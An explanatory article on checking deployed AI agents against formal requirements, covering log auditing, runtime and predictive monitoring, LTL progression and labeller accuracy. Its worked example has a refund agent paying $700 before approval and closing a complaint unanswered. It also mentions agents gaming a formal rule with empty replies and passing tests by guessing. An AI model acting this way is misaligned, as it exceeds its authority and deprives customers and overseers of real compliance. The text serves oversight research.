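# Log auditing, runtime monitoring, predictive monitoring and intervention for deployed AI systems

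## The four modes of assessment

A deployed AI system is one that people outside its development team already use, such as a chatbot on a shop's website or an agent that books travel. Assessing it means finding out whether its behaviour meets stated requirements. The assessor often has access only to the system's inputs and outputs, because the company that trained the model keeps the weights and the surrounding code may belong to a contractor. Such a system is called a black-box system, and its trace is the sequence of its input-output pairs so far.

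A requirement is a statement of what the system must or must not do over time, precise enough to check against a trace. Given a requirement and a trace, an assessor can check the stored trace after the events, check it as it grows, estimate the chance of a future violation, or change an input or output to prevent one.

AI systems still need these forms of assessment even if they were tested before release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give the usual reasons: the data a system receives in use drift away from the test data, users change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and people use it in ways nobody planned. Makers can also tune a product to its test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

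### A refund agent and its trace

Suppose a company that sells household electronics puts a language-model agent on its customer-service desk. The company rents the model from a provider. The agent can write to customers, look up orders, write to a human supervisor and issue refunds. The company sets three requirements:

- R1: no refund over $500 before human approval.
- R2: every complaint is eventually answered.
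- R3: refusal rates for two customer groups differ by at most 5 percentage points.

One conversation then runs as follows.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer complains that a $700 television arrived cracked | Agent opens a case file |
| 2 | None | Agent looks up the order |
| 3 | Order record | Agent asks the supervisor to approve a refund |
| 4 | None | Agent issues a $700 refund |
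| 5 | Supervisor's approval | Agent adds the approval to the case file |
| 6 | None | Agent closes the conversation without answering the complaint |

The agent broke R1 at step 4. The approval at step 5 does not repair this, because R1 requires approval before the refund. An auditor who only checked that the conversation contained one large refund and one approval would miss the violation.

R2 is harder to judge. Assume that the company counts only a message to the customer as an answer, not the money. Then no answer to the complaint has gone out by step 6, but the agent could still write the next morning. Whether R2 has failed therefore depends on whether the trace is over.

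R3 cannot be assessed here because it compares refusal rates between customer groups, which requires many conversations and a record of each customer's group. Refusal rates of 12% and 16% would meet R3, but rates of 12% and 18% would not.

### The black-box model

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, supply the formal model that the four modes share. Let I be the set of possible inputs and O the set of possible outputs. At step t the system M receives an input iₜ and produces

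oₜ = M(hₜ), where hₜ = (i₁, o₁, i₂, o₂, …, iₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, iₜ).

Each output depends on the current input and all earlier inputs and outputs. At step 4, the refund agent acts on the complaint, the order record and its own request for approval. The set I also contains an empty input, which lets the system act several times in a row without new input, as at steps 2, 4 and 6. Alamdari and colleagues do the same for plain text generation, where each sentence can count as one output and every sentence after the first has an empty input. The assessor chooses how much behaviour makes up a step. In the refund trace, a step is one message or one action.

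As written, M is a function, so the same history always yields the same output. Deployed language models, however, usually sample their outputs, so an agent that issued the refund at step 4 might have waited if given the same three steps again. M(hₜ) is therefore better read as a probability distribution over O, with oₜ as one draw from it. One of Alamdari and colleagues' prediction methods relies on this reading. It generates several outputs from the same history and next input and calculates the share that leads to a violation. If M were strictly a function, these outputs would be identical and the share for the next step could only be 0 or 1. Alamdari and colleagues also describe drawing samples from the distribution that M defines. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce agent safety, likewise treats an agent's plan as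 the product of a random process.

The randomness does not affect the assessment of an existing trace, because a requirement can be evaluated on the trace alone, without M. It does matter when someone uses that trace to predict the next one, since a conversation that meets the requirement is only one sample, and another with the same opening may violate it.

Another weakness of the model is that M depends only on the history. If the provider switches to a new version of the language model without notice, the same history gives a different distribution, and the trace doesn't record the change. Real products also combine several models with databases and other automated systems, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, so M has to represent the whole product, not just the language model inside it.

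All of this also depends on what the company records. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs from three public test collections through an existing monitoring program. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so requirements about history became checks for risky types of action. Similarly, if the refund trace lacked the supervisor's message, R1 would become "flag every refund over $500", a much cruder rule.

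### What goes in and what comes out

Alamdari and colleagues treat a requirement as a function f from traces to values, such as the three verdicts "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided so far". Each mode is then a program built around f.

A log auditor takes a stored trace and returns a list of verdicts, one for the first pair, one for the first two pairs, and so on to the end of the trace. For R1 on the refund trace, the list is undecided, undecided, undecided, violated, violated, violated. It shows that the trace violated R1 and at which step.

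A runtime monitor takes each new input-output pair as it arrives and returns the current verdict. On R1, it returns "violated" within moments of step 4, but by then the agent has issued the refund. Any runtime monitor can also serve as a log auditor by running over the stored trace pair by pair from the beginning. In principle, a log auditor can also serve as a runtime monitor, because the last verdict in its list is the current one, but an auditor that needs an hour per trace is of little use during live operation.

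A predictive monitor takes the trace so far and a horizon, the number of future steps to cover, and returns the probability that a violation occurs within the horizon. If it ran after step 3 with a horizon of one step, it would estimate the chance that the agent's next action is to pay out without approval. The monitor only produces the estimate, so a person or another program has to act on it.

An intervening monitor takes the trace, the incoming input and the system's proposed output, and returns the input and output that will go through, which may differ from the originals. For the refund agent, it could hold back the $700 at step 4 until the approval arrives at step 5. The formal definition requires only that the returned pair have no higher predicted probability of violation than the original pair. A program that never changes anything meets this definition, so calling a product an "intervening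 monitor" doesn't show that it prevents many violations.

### Where the modes come from

These methods are older than language models, and most of them come from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks a program by examining its executions. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019) traces the field under that name to a 2001 workshop, which became a yearly conference in 2010. Model checking, an older related technique, examines every possible execution of a system, or of a mathematical model of it, and the number of states to explore soon becomes unmanageable. Runtime verification gives up that coverage and checks only the execution that is taking place.

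Runtime monitoring can also work without a model of the system, so it suits black boxes. Its limitation, described in Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), is that some verdicts stay inconclusive because an observer sees only a finite beginning of an execution that may go on forever. Ahrendt and colleagues' taxonomy already distinguishes monitors that run after the system has stopped from monitors that run alongside it, and passive monitors from active ones that affect the execution. These categories resemble three of the four modes: log auditing, runtime monitoring and intervention.

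Business auditing developed log checking independently. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on corporate accounting, companies wanted to know whether their staff followed documented procedures. In *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, Rozinat and van der Aalst compared event logs, with one trace per case, against formal models of the procedure. In their running example, an insurer must consult an expert on every high-value claim. The comparison identifies 51 of 1,459 cases in one constructed log that skip this step. The check closely resembles R1, with an expert in place of the supervisor.

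R3, by contrast, derives from the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to measure racial discrimination in housing. Researchers approach landlords or employers with applicants who are alike except for, say, race, and compare how they fare. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed doing the same to internet platforms, and Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, later surveyed the approach as a way of understanding such systems from the outside. Sandvig and colleagues stress that a single odd result can have any number of causes and that the harm lies in a widespread pattern, which is why R3 concerns rates rather than any one customer.

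Alamdari and colleagues mostly adapt classical monitors to language models. Classical monitors rely on the relevant events being plain facts in the data. A language model produces prose, so someone or something has to decide whether, for example, a given paragraph answers a complaint. A component called the labeller does this by turning raw inputs and outputs into true-or-false facts.

### Observing, querying and altering

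The modes need different powers over the system, and the word "black-box" hides the difference.

The weakest of these powers is passive observation, in which the assessor receives traces of conversations that would have taken place anyway. This is enough for a log auditor, and also for a runtime monitor if the pairs arrive while the system runs rather than in a weekly export. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) notes that checking after the fact only requires the system to write a log, whereas live checking adds code and delay but is worthwhile where a late reaction would be dangerous, as in a power plant.

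Passive observation is poor at identifying causes. Suppose the refund agent refuses one customer group more often. The members of that group may have filed weaker claims, or the agent may be reacting to their names, and the stored conversations may not distinguish these explanations. Sandvig and colleagues raise this objection to audits in which users simply share their normal interactions with a platform. Such audits also fail when the participating users do not vary enough on the trait being studied.

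In querying, the assessor chooses the inputs, for example by sending a refund agent pairs of complaints that differ only in the customer's name. An outsider who does this with invented accounts may breach the platform's terms of service and, in the United States, risk liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a drawback that Sandvig and colleagues discuss at length.

Prediction by sampling requires more than an ordinary query because the assessor must be able to restart the system from a given history several times without real effects. For example, rehearsing step 4 must not actually pay out $700. Other prediction methods, such as asking a separate language model to estimate the risk from the trace, can work with passive observation alone.

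Altering means intercepting what the system receives or releases, with the power to change it. Every monitor that intervenes needs this power, but not all of them need the power to query. A payment gateway that holds refunds over $500 can stop step 4 without being able to query the agent. An intervention that discards a bad output and requests a new one needs both powers.

Published definitions of black-box access differ on these points. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as the ability to query a system and analyse the outputs, and classes a model's written reasoning as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it as having inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour, without mentioning querying, and classes records of an agent's tool calls as grey-box. Under the second paper's definitions, the company with the refund agent has grey-box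 access to its own product, even though it has never had the model's weights. An agreement that grants an auditor "black-box access" is therefore ambiguous unless it also lists which records the auditor gets and whether test inputs are allowed.

### Who uses them

Model developers have the deepest access and could inspect a model's internals, but they can also use the four modes, since a requirement such as R1 concerns conduct rather than weights. The more typical user is a company that deploys someone else's model. It runs the software around the model, so it can usually observe, query and alter, but it cannot inspect the internals. *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, the version of the framework that Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2025, is intended for small and medium-sized firms without much AI expertise,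 as well as outside developers and evaluators. In the 2026 paper, the same researchers cite Air Canada, which was held responsible in 2024 for false statements by its chatbot, as a warning to such firms.

Outside auditors generally have less access. Vadlamani and colleagues list civil-society groups and independent researchers as having black-box access, trusted third-party auditors as having somewhat more, and regulators as having more still. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* places an outside regulator who arrives after an incident at the black-box end, and adds that the same party may have different access in different incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that third-party access to the most advanced systems is still at the developer's discretion.

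An outside auditor's advantage is independence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public and other outside parties do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. It also warns that when an external audit comes after deployment, harm may spread before it is remedied. The refund company could reasonably have its own staff run the live monitor and an outside auditor check the stored traces every quarter. The auditor would then depend on the company for complete logs, because a refund missing from the log will not show up as a violation of R1.

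## Writing a requirement that can be checked

Before a program can check R1, someone has to turn the English sentence into a formula with one fixed meaning. They start by listing the facts that the requirement depends on. R1 depends on *refund*, which is true at a step where the agent pays out more than $500, and *approved*, which is true at the step where the supervisor's approval arrives. R2 depends on *complaint* and *answered*. On the six-step trace, *complaint* is true at step 1, *refund* at step 4 and *approved* at step 5, while *answered* is never true. The labeller assigns these values, and we assume for now that it makes no mistakes.

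### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins such facts with "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (written →), and adds a few operators that describe order in time. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

| Operator | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next | ○ | The agent looks up the order at the very next step |
| eventually | ◇ | The agent closes the case at some point |
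| always | □ | At every step, the agent keeps card numbers out of its messages |
| until | U | The case stays open until the agent answers, and the answer does come |
| weak until | W | The case stays open until the agent answers, or stays open for ever |

A formula is true or false at a position in an infinite sequence of steps. "Next φ" is true at position i if φ is true at position i + 1. "φ until ψ" is true at i if ψ is true at some position k, with k ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including k. The other operators are abbreviations: "eventually φ" means "true until φ", "always φ" means "not eventually not φ", and "φ weak-until ψ" means "(φ until ψ) or always φ". The two requirements become:

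R1 = (not refund) weak-until approved

R2 = always (complaint → eventually answered)

R1 needs the weak operator because plain "until" would require an approval in every conversation, and most conversations involve no large refund and therefore no approval. The formula also allows the approval and the refund to fall in the same step, because the part before "until" only has to hold at earlier positions. This is correct here, since an input comes before the output of the same step.

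### Three verdicts

LTL defines truth on infinite sequences, but a monitor only ever has a finite beginning. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by asking about every way in which the trace could continue:

- The verdict is "satisfied" if every infinite continuation makes the formula true.
- The verdict is "violated" if no infinite continuation makes it true.
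- The verdict is "undecided" if some continuations make it true and others make it false.

A definite verdict is therefore final. It also comes as early as the observations allow, which is when every possible continuation would give the same verdict. Bauer and colleagues argue that using only two truth values would be misleading. After step 3 of the refund trace, for example, "true" would suggest that the danger has passed, and "false" would report a violation that has not happened.

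A monitor therefore cannot always compute the verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first step, "eventually answered" and "eventually not answered" are both undecided, but "eventually answered or eventually not answered" is already satisfied, because the agent must either answer or not answer at step 1. If the second part is changed to "eventually approved", both parts are still undecided, and so is the whole formula. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) uses a similar pair of formulas to explain the problem, and avoids it by combining sets of traces instead of verdicts. A working monitor also has to carry more information than a verdict from one step to the next.

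### Progression

One thing it can carry is the formula itself. Progression rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. The rules are short:

- A fact becomes True if it holds at this step and False if it doesn't.
- "Not", "and" and "or" stay in place while the rules rewrite their parts.
- "Next φ" becomes φ.
- "Always φ" becomes "(φ rewritten) and always φ".
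- "Eventually φ" becomes "(φ rewritten) or eventually φ".
- "φ until ψ" becomes "(ψ rewritten) or ((φ rewritten) and (φ until ψ))", and weak until follows the same pattern.

Ordinary simplification then removes what has become trivial, so that "False or X" turns into X. At each of the first three steps of the refund trace, *approved* and *refund* are both false, and R1 becomes

False or (True and R1) = R1.

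The monitor is where it started and returns "undecided". At step 4 *refund* is true and *approved* is still false, so R1 becomes

False or (False and R1) = False.

The approval arrives at step 5, but R1 is already False by then, and False rewrites to False whatever happens. If the approval had come at step 4 and the refund at step 5, R1 would have become True at step 4 and stayed True.

| Step | True facts | What remains of R1 | What remains of R2 |
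|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complaint | R1 | eventually answered, and R2 |
| 2 | none | R1 | eventually answered, and R2 |
| 3 | none | R1 | eventually answered, and R2 |
| 4 | refund | False | eventually answered, and R2 |
| 5 | approved | False | eventually answered, and R2 |
| 6 | none | False | eventually answered, and R2 |

Most runtime monitors instead compile the formula into a finite-state machine in advance. Bauer and colleagues give a construction that yields the smallest possible deterministic machine. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for language-model systems because the requirement stays readable. A supervisor can see from the leftover "eventually answered" that the agent still has to answer the customer, and the company can add a requirement at any time without rebuilding anything. However, repeated rewriting can make a formula grow exponentially. According to Amjad and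 colleagues, two groups that used the technique found that simplifying after every step kept formulas manageable in most practical cases, though bad cases still exist.

### Requirements that no finite trace can settle

The last column of the table can never reach True or False. If the agent answers the next morning, "eventually answered" becomes True and drops out, leaving R2, which is undecided because another complaint may arrive. If the agent stays silent for a year, the verdict is still undecided because the agent could answer the next day. Amjad and colleagues prove this for the general form "every request is eventually acknowledged". No finite trace gives a definite verdict, because any finite trace can continue with acknowledgements for ever, which satisfies the formula, or with unacknowledged requests for ever, which violates it.

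A requirement is monitorable after a given trace if some continuation would produce a definite verdict. R1 is undecided after step 3 but monitorable, since the next step could settle it either way. R2 is not monitorable even at the start, so a dashboard tracking it would show "undecided" whether the agent answered every customer or none.

Requirements other than safety requirements can also be worth monitoring. No finite trace can violate the liveness requirement "The agent eventually answers this complaint", but a monitor can return "satisfied" as soon as the agent answers. Whenever a requirement of this kind is met, a finite trace can confirm it. Bauer and colleagues show that some monitorable requirements are neither of this kind nor safety requirements. No finite trace can confirm or refute R2, because the "always" in front prevents confirmation and the "eventually" inside prevents refutation.

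One response is to add weaker verdicts. RV-LTL, a four-valued version of the logic, splits "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on whether the formula would hold if the trace stopped now. R2 would be presumably violated after step 6 and presumably satisfied once the answer went out. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses such verdicts for agents that call tools. Its monitor blocks only permanent violations and leaves an unmet obligation pending until the session ends, when it counts as a failure. Amjad and colleagues find presumptive verdicts rather arbitrary for formulas that nest "always" and "eventually". For example, if a lamp should be on infinitely often, the verdict depends only on whether it was on at the last observation. On the refund desk, the same verdict would work as a list of open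 complaints but would be a poor judgement of how the agent behaves.

### Adding a deadline

The other response is to change the requirement. Let the company demand an answer within five steps of a complaint:

R2′ = always (complaint → answered within 5 steps)

This is still plain LTL, because "answered within 5 steps" abbreviates "answered, or next (answered within 4 steps)", and so on down to "answered within 0 steps", which means answered now. Progression lowers the limit by one at each step, so after step 1 the formula requires an answer within 4 steps, and after step 5 it requires one at step 6. No answer comes at step 6, so R2′ becomes False. Every violation of R2′ now shows at a definite step and nothing later can undo it, which makes R2′ a safety requirement. The monitor still can never return the verdict "satisfied", because there can always be another complaint.

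Alamdari and colleagues use a rule of this kind in one of their test environments, a text game about cooking. The agent may take the knife only if it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps. If it doesn't, the monitor must report a violation at the fourth step and no earlier.

However, R2′ is a different requirement from R2. An answer at step 7 satisfies R2 but violates R2′, so someone at the company has to choose the number and justify it. The number of steps is also a poor measure of how long a customer has waited. A busy agent may take five steps in a few seconds, while an agent that closes the conversation and does nothing produces no further steps, so it never misses the deadline.

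A deadline of 24 hours needs operators that refer to clock time, as in

always (complaint → eventually, within 24 hours, answered).

Logics with such operators are called metric or timed. Bauer and colleagues extend their three verdicts to one of them, TLTL, whose formulas can refer to the time since an event last occurred and the time until it next occurs. This makes monitoring considerably more complicated, because a monitor can't measure the time until a future event and has to track constraints on when the event can occur instead. The log must also contain timestamps, which were missing from all the recorded agent runs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed. The monitor also needs its own clock to detect that hour 24 has passed when nothing is being logged.

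### What the soundness theorem promises

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their progression-based monitor is sound if the labeller never assigns a wrong fact and never leaves out a relevant one. Soundness here means that, for every LTL formula and every finite trace, if the monitor returns "violated", no continuation of the trace can satisfy the formula, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can violate it.

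The proof uses a property of single steps that also underlies Bauer and Falcone's *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011): a sequence satisfies a formula exactly when the sequence without its first step satisfies the rewritten formula. Applying this once per step shows that the trace with its continuation satisfies R1 exactly when the continuation satisfies what remains of R1. If False remains, no continuation can make the trace satisfy R1.

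If the condition fails, the monitor's verdict can be wrong. For example, if the labeller mistook the agent's request at step 3 for an approval, R1 would become True, and the monitor would permanently report "satisfied" even though $700 left the company at step 4. The theorem also covers only the formula as written, so it doesn't protect against a formula that fails to express what the company meant.

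Progression is also incomplete, meaning it may return "undecided" even when every continuation would give the same verdict. In Amjad and colleagues' example, "next a, or next not a" is always true, but a simplifier that only reduces expressions containing True or False does not detect this until it processes another step.

That delay is harmless, but others can do harm. Suppose the legal department adds a rule that the agent must never answer a customer who has threatened to sue, and a customer then complains and threatens to sue in the same message. R2 now requires "eventually answered", and the new rule requires "always not answered". No continuation satisfies both, so the combined requirement is already violated. A simple rewriter doesn't check whether the two remaining conditions conflict, so it returns "undecided" until the agent answers, which may never happen.

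Amjad and colleagues prove that progression catches every such case if the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true and every formula that can never be true. Recognising them all takes a lot of computation. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes that exact three-valued checking is PSPACE-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known. The alternative semantics in the same paper runs in polynomial time but cannot recognise these formulas. Bauer and Falcone regard the problem cases as mostly theoretical and rare in real specifications, and Alamdari and colleagues rely on that judgement. It is plausible for a single requirement written by one person, but conflicts like the one above seem much more likely with thirty requirements from four departments.

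A company can check for conflicts between requirements before deployment, when a slow check does no harm, and Xiao and colleagues build this kind of analysis into their system. R2 and the legal department's rule can both be satisfied if nobody threatens to sue, so the check will find a conflict between them only if it also assumes that a customer complains and threatens to sue in the same message.

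### Where plain LTL is too weak

The formula for R1 has a hole that the six-step trace does not reveal. Once the supervisor has approved anything at all, R1 turns into True and stays there. If the same customer then asks for $900 back on a refrigerator, the agent can pay without asking anyone and the verdict is still "satisfied". The company meant that each refund needs its own approval:

for every order x: (not refund(x)) weak-until approved(x)

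Plain LTL has no "for every" and no variables, because its facts are fixed in advance. First-order extensions add both. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why they are needed, using a recorded agent run on dashcam video. The rule was that any intermediate result that requires validation must pass it before another component uses that same result. The agent estimated the camera's motion, used the unvalidated estimate to mark moving objects, and validated only the final output, which passed. Each call looked harmless by itself. A rule without a variable would accept validation of any earlier file in place of validation of the motion estimate, just as the first version of R1 accepts approval for the television as approval for the refrigerator.

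Such rules remain checkable because a recorded trace is finite. Li and colleagues replace the variable with the concrete items that occur in the run and pass the resulting variable-free formula to an automatic solver. If the items are known beforehand, a team can make the substitution by hand. In the delivery-planning environment that Alamdari and colleagues use, the rule that nobody may load a package more than once appears as 12 rules, one for each package. A refund desk doesn't know its order numbers in advance, so its monitor has to create a new copy of R1 whenever a new order number appears.

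Amounts raise a related problem, because *approved* is true even when the approval was for $70 and the refund is $700. Xiao and colleagues solve this by putting the data into the facts. Their monitor can store a value from an earlier call or keep a running count, and a fact can then compare the current call with it, as in "this refund is no larger than the approved amount". The formula still contains only true-or-false facts. This works well for limits within one conversation, but it can't check R3, which spans many conversations.

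### Translating from English

Few people who write company policies can write LTL. Alamdari and colleagues expect that many users will state requirements in ordinary language and have software, including language models, translate them. In their experiments, they compiled the delivery rules automatically from a formal planning language and translated the rules for the other two environments by hand, so they did not test automatic translation from ordinary language.

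Limited evidence suggests that language models often translate requirements into formal languages incorrectly. A survey by Dantas and colleagues finds that the models' output usually has correct syntax but often has the wrong meaning. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were semantically correct. That benchmark used PDDL, a language for planning problems, so the figures may not carry over to LTL, and the survey rates the evidence for most of its main claims as very low in certainty. The finding is still worrying, because a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces definite verdicts about the wrong requirement.

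Part of the trouble is that English is ambiguous. One of the test sentences of Alamdari and colleagues is "Whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle appears." This doesn't specify whether a circle must ever appear. Their precise version requires one, so the formula uses plain "until". R1 has nearly the same wording, but the event after its "until" need not ever happen. A translator, human or machine, cannot tell from the wording which meaning is intended and has to know what the company wants.

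The best way to test a translation is to write down a few short conversations, decide what the verdict on each ought to be, and only then run the formula. Four complete conversations are enough to separate three candidates for R1:

| Complete conversation | Intended | Until | Weak until | Weak until, per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, then refund | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
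| Refund, then approval | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| No large refund, no approval | allowed | violation | allowed | allowed |
| Approval for one order, then refunds on two | violation | allowed | allowed | violation |

The test works only if the third conversation is complete. While a conversation is still running, "until" and "weak until" give the same verdict on R1 at every step, because an approval could still arrive. An auditor would discover the mistake only after closing the records and finding thousands of compliant conversations marked as violations.

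A program can find some translation errors without example traces. It can check whether a formula is true of every trace or of none, and either result means that the translation is wrong. It can also search for a trace on which two independent translations of the same sentence disagree. The person who wrote the policy can then read a description of that trace in English and decide whether the conversation should count as a violation.

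Li and colleagues automatically compile the written specifications of agent "skills", which are packaged instructions and tools, into formal policies. On 152 labelled runs, their system caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. These figures measure the whole process from English text to alarm, so they show that automatic translation can be good enough to use in some settings, but not how many individual translations were correct.

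A correct formula helps only if a program evaluates it. Alamdari and colleagues asked language models to judge seven temporal patterns. They worded the patterns informally, precisely, and precisely with the LTL formula attached. No format reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns.

### The objection to formalising norms

Critics of this approach argue that writing a norm as a formula narrows it. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues named this problem the "Formalism Trap", in which a formal representation fails to capture the full complexity of a social concept such as fairness. For example, the norm behind R2 is presumably that the company should take complaints seriously, but the formula only requires a message. An automatic "We have received your complaint" would satisfy it if the labeller counts that as an answer. An agent, or a manager with a target to meet, could then comply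 fully with R2 without helping anyone.

Alamdari and colleagues largely accept an objection they raise against their own work, that formal specification is a sociotechnical practice in which people choose what to monitor, how to translate it and whose interests come first. They reply that audits alone cannot produce accountability, and that their method is a tool for use within a wider set of institutions. They also limit their claim to requirements that suit linear temporal logic (LTL), and recommend formal languages when others need to understand the user's intent precisely.

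This reply concedes more than it needs to. A human reviewer or language model applying "take complaints seriously" to a conversation also has to choose a narrower meaning, and may choose a different one the next day. The formula at least records the choice, so a customer's lawyer or a regulator can challenge the 24 hours or the $500. Formalising a requirement can also expose faults in the English original. Li and colleagues checked 216 runs of published skills and found a defect, acknowledged by the maintainer, in how the written specifications of NVIDIA's skills fitted together.

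But the defence works only if someone outside the company can see and understand the formula, and customers do not read LTL. The company would have to publish each requirement in precise English next to its formula, with a few of the test conversations. Some norms are hard to state precisely, such as courtesy towards a grieving customer, and it is better to have human reviewers judge these than to replace them with facts that are easy to label.

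## Turning outputs into events

The formula for R1 uses the facts *refund* and *approved*, but the refund trace contains only a payment call and a supervisor's message, so the labeller has to extract the facts from these. Alamdari and colleagues define the labeller as a function L that takes the whole trace so far and returns the set of facts that hold at the latest step. At step 4, it should return {*refund*}. Almost anything that does this counts as a labeller, including unit tests, classifiers, language models and people.

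### Code, classifiers, language models and people

When a fact appears in a structured record, code is the most dependable way to label it. The refund agent pays by calling a tool with an order number and an amount. A one-line program can set *refund* to true when the amount exceeds $500 and the tool's result shows that the payment went through. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) takes its basic facts from such records. It stores each call's name, arguments, result and position, and checks temporal rules against these without a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

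However, a program can detect only what its author thought to check for. Elkoussy and Perez also tested whether agents' answers to questions about software projects rested on evidence. Their program extracted every file path, identifier and number from an answer and checked that each had appeared in a tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes automatically. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more answers passed, but most of the additional passes were refusals.

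A classifier is a small model that sorts text into categories, such as complaints and everything else. It uses little enough compute to run on every message, and it returns a score, so the company can choose the cut-off. A low cut-off catches more complaints but also flags more messages that aren't complaints. The company first has to collect labelled examples, and it needs new ones when customers or the agent start to write differently.

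A language model needs only a description of the fact and perhaps a few examples. Alamdari and colleagues give the model the text of a step and the facts in question, and ask whether the action makes those facts true. This handles phrasing nobody anticipated, but it requires at least one call per step, and the model may label the same message differently at another time.

People can settle cases that require judgement, but they are too slow to label every step, so they mainly supply reference labels. They need to base these labels on what the system actually did. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) started with one label per test case. After reading all 600 traces that five models produced on these cases, they changed the labels of 32 traces (5.3%).

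A company can often avoid the harder kinds of labelling by changing its product. For example, if a supervisor approves refunds in free text, a language model has to classify whether a reply such as "fine, but check the serial number first" is an approval. Ordinary code can label the approval if the supervisor instead presses a button that records the order and the amount.

### Labels that depend on earlier steps

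A single output may show only part of what the labeller needs. "Yes, go ahead" at step 5 is an approval only because the agent asked for one at step 3. The labeller also needs earlier steps to recognise that two $350 refunds on one television total more than $500, or to tell which complaint a message answers. Alamdari and colleagues let L depend on the whole trace for this reason.

Sending the whole conversation to a language model at every step is expensive, and long inputs may also make errors more likely. Where possible, code should keep track of earlier messages instead. For example, it can store a list of open requests and a running total per order, and give the model only the new message and the relevant entry.

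Memory can also move from the formula to the labeller. Let *on record* be true from the moment an approval arrives until the end of the conversation. R1 then becomes

always (refund → on record)

and exactly the same traces violate it as before. The formula is simpler because the labeller now remembers the approval, but an error in that memory affects every later step.

Some facts a labeller needs are not in the trace. Wu and Gong study violations that depend on information missing from the agent's context, such as an attribute of a person or document. At the refund desk, the supervisor who approved the $700 might have lost the authority to do so last week. The conversation would not show this, so the company has to connect the labeller to its personnel records.

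### Checking a labeller by hand

To test a labeller, the company has people label a sample of steps and compares the two sets of labels separately for each fact. Suppose the people find 20 approvals in 1,000 steps, and the labeller finds 18 of these but also reports 10 approvals that never happened.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all steps with the right label | 98.8% |
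| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of real approvals that the labeller found | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of steps without an approval that it labelled correctly | 99.0% |
| Precision | Share of reported approvals that were real | 64% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.75 |

Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a labeller that never reported an approval would still score 98%. Raw agreement between two labellers has the same weakness. Elkoussy and Perez compared their code-based evidence check with a language model that read the same traces, and the two agreed on 77.6% of them. The code passed 20.9% of the answers and the model passed 6.4%. Two labellers choosing at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.09. They conclude that the model treats the code's check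 as necessary but not sufficient. Their figures don't support this, since they imply that more than half of the answers the model accepted had failed the code's check.

Rare facts make sampling difficult, because a random sample of 1,000 steps may contain hardly any approvals. One solution is to sample flagged and unflagged steps separately, so that the check includes enough of the steps that the labeller flagged. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this with transcripts in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They used language models to look for flaws in tests by scanning transcripts of AI agents taking them. For each test, they aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, and then weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented.

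Weighting can change the estimated sensitivity substantially. Suppose the refund company has 100,000 steps and the labeller flags 1,000 of them as approvals. Reviewers check 200 flagged steps and 200 unflagged ones. They confirm 180 of the flagged approvals and find 2 approvals that the labeller missed. Without weights, the estimated sensitivity is 180 out of 182, or 99%. Scaled up to the full groups, those counts imply about 900 real approvals among the flagged steps and about 990 among the 99,000 unflagged steps, so the weighted estimate is 48%. That estimate is imprecise because the 990 is extrapolated from only two steps. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed positives, and they struggled to reach that number even though they oversampled flagged transcripts.

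A model's accuracy in detecting one fact is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In the same study, GPT-5.4 found 93% of the transcripts in which an agent could pass by guessing, but only 25% of those with an ambiguous answer format. These figures may be too high, because the human graders could see the scanners' output while grading. It is better to hide that output until the grader has decided.

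Once the company knows the two error rates, it can correct its counts. If the labeller flags a share p of the steps, with sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, the true share is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

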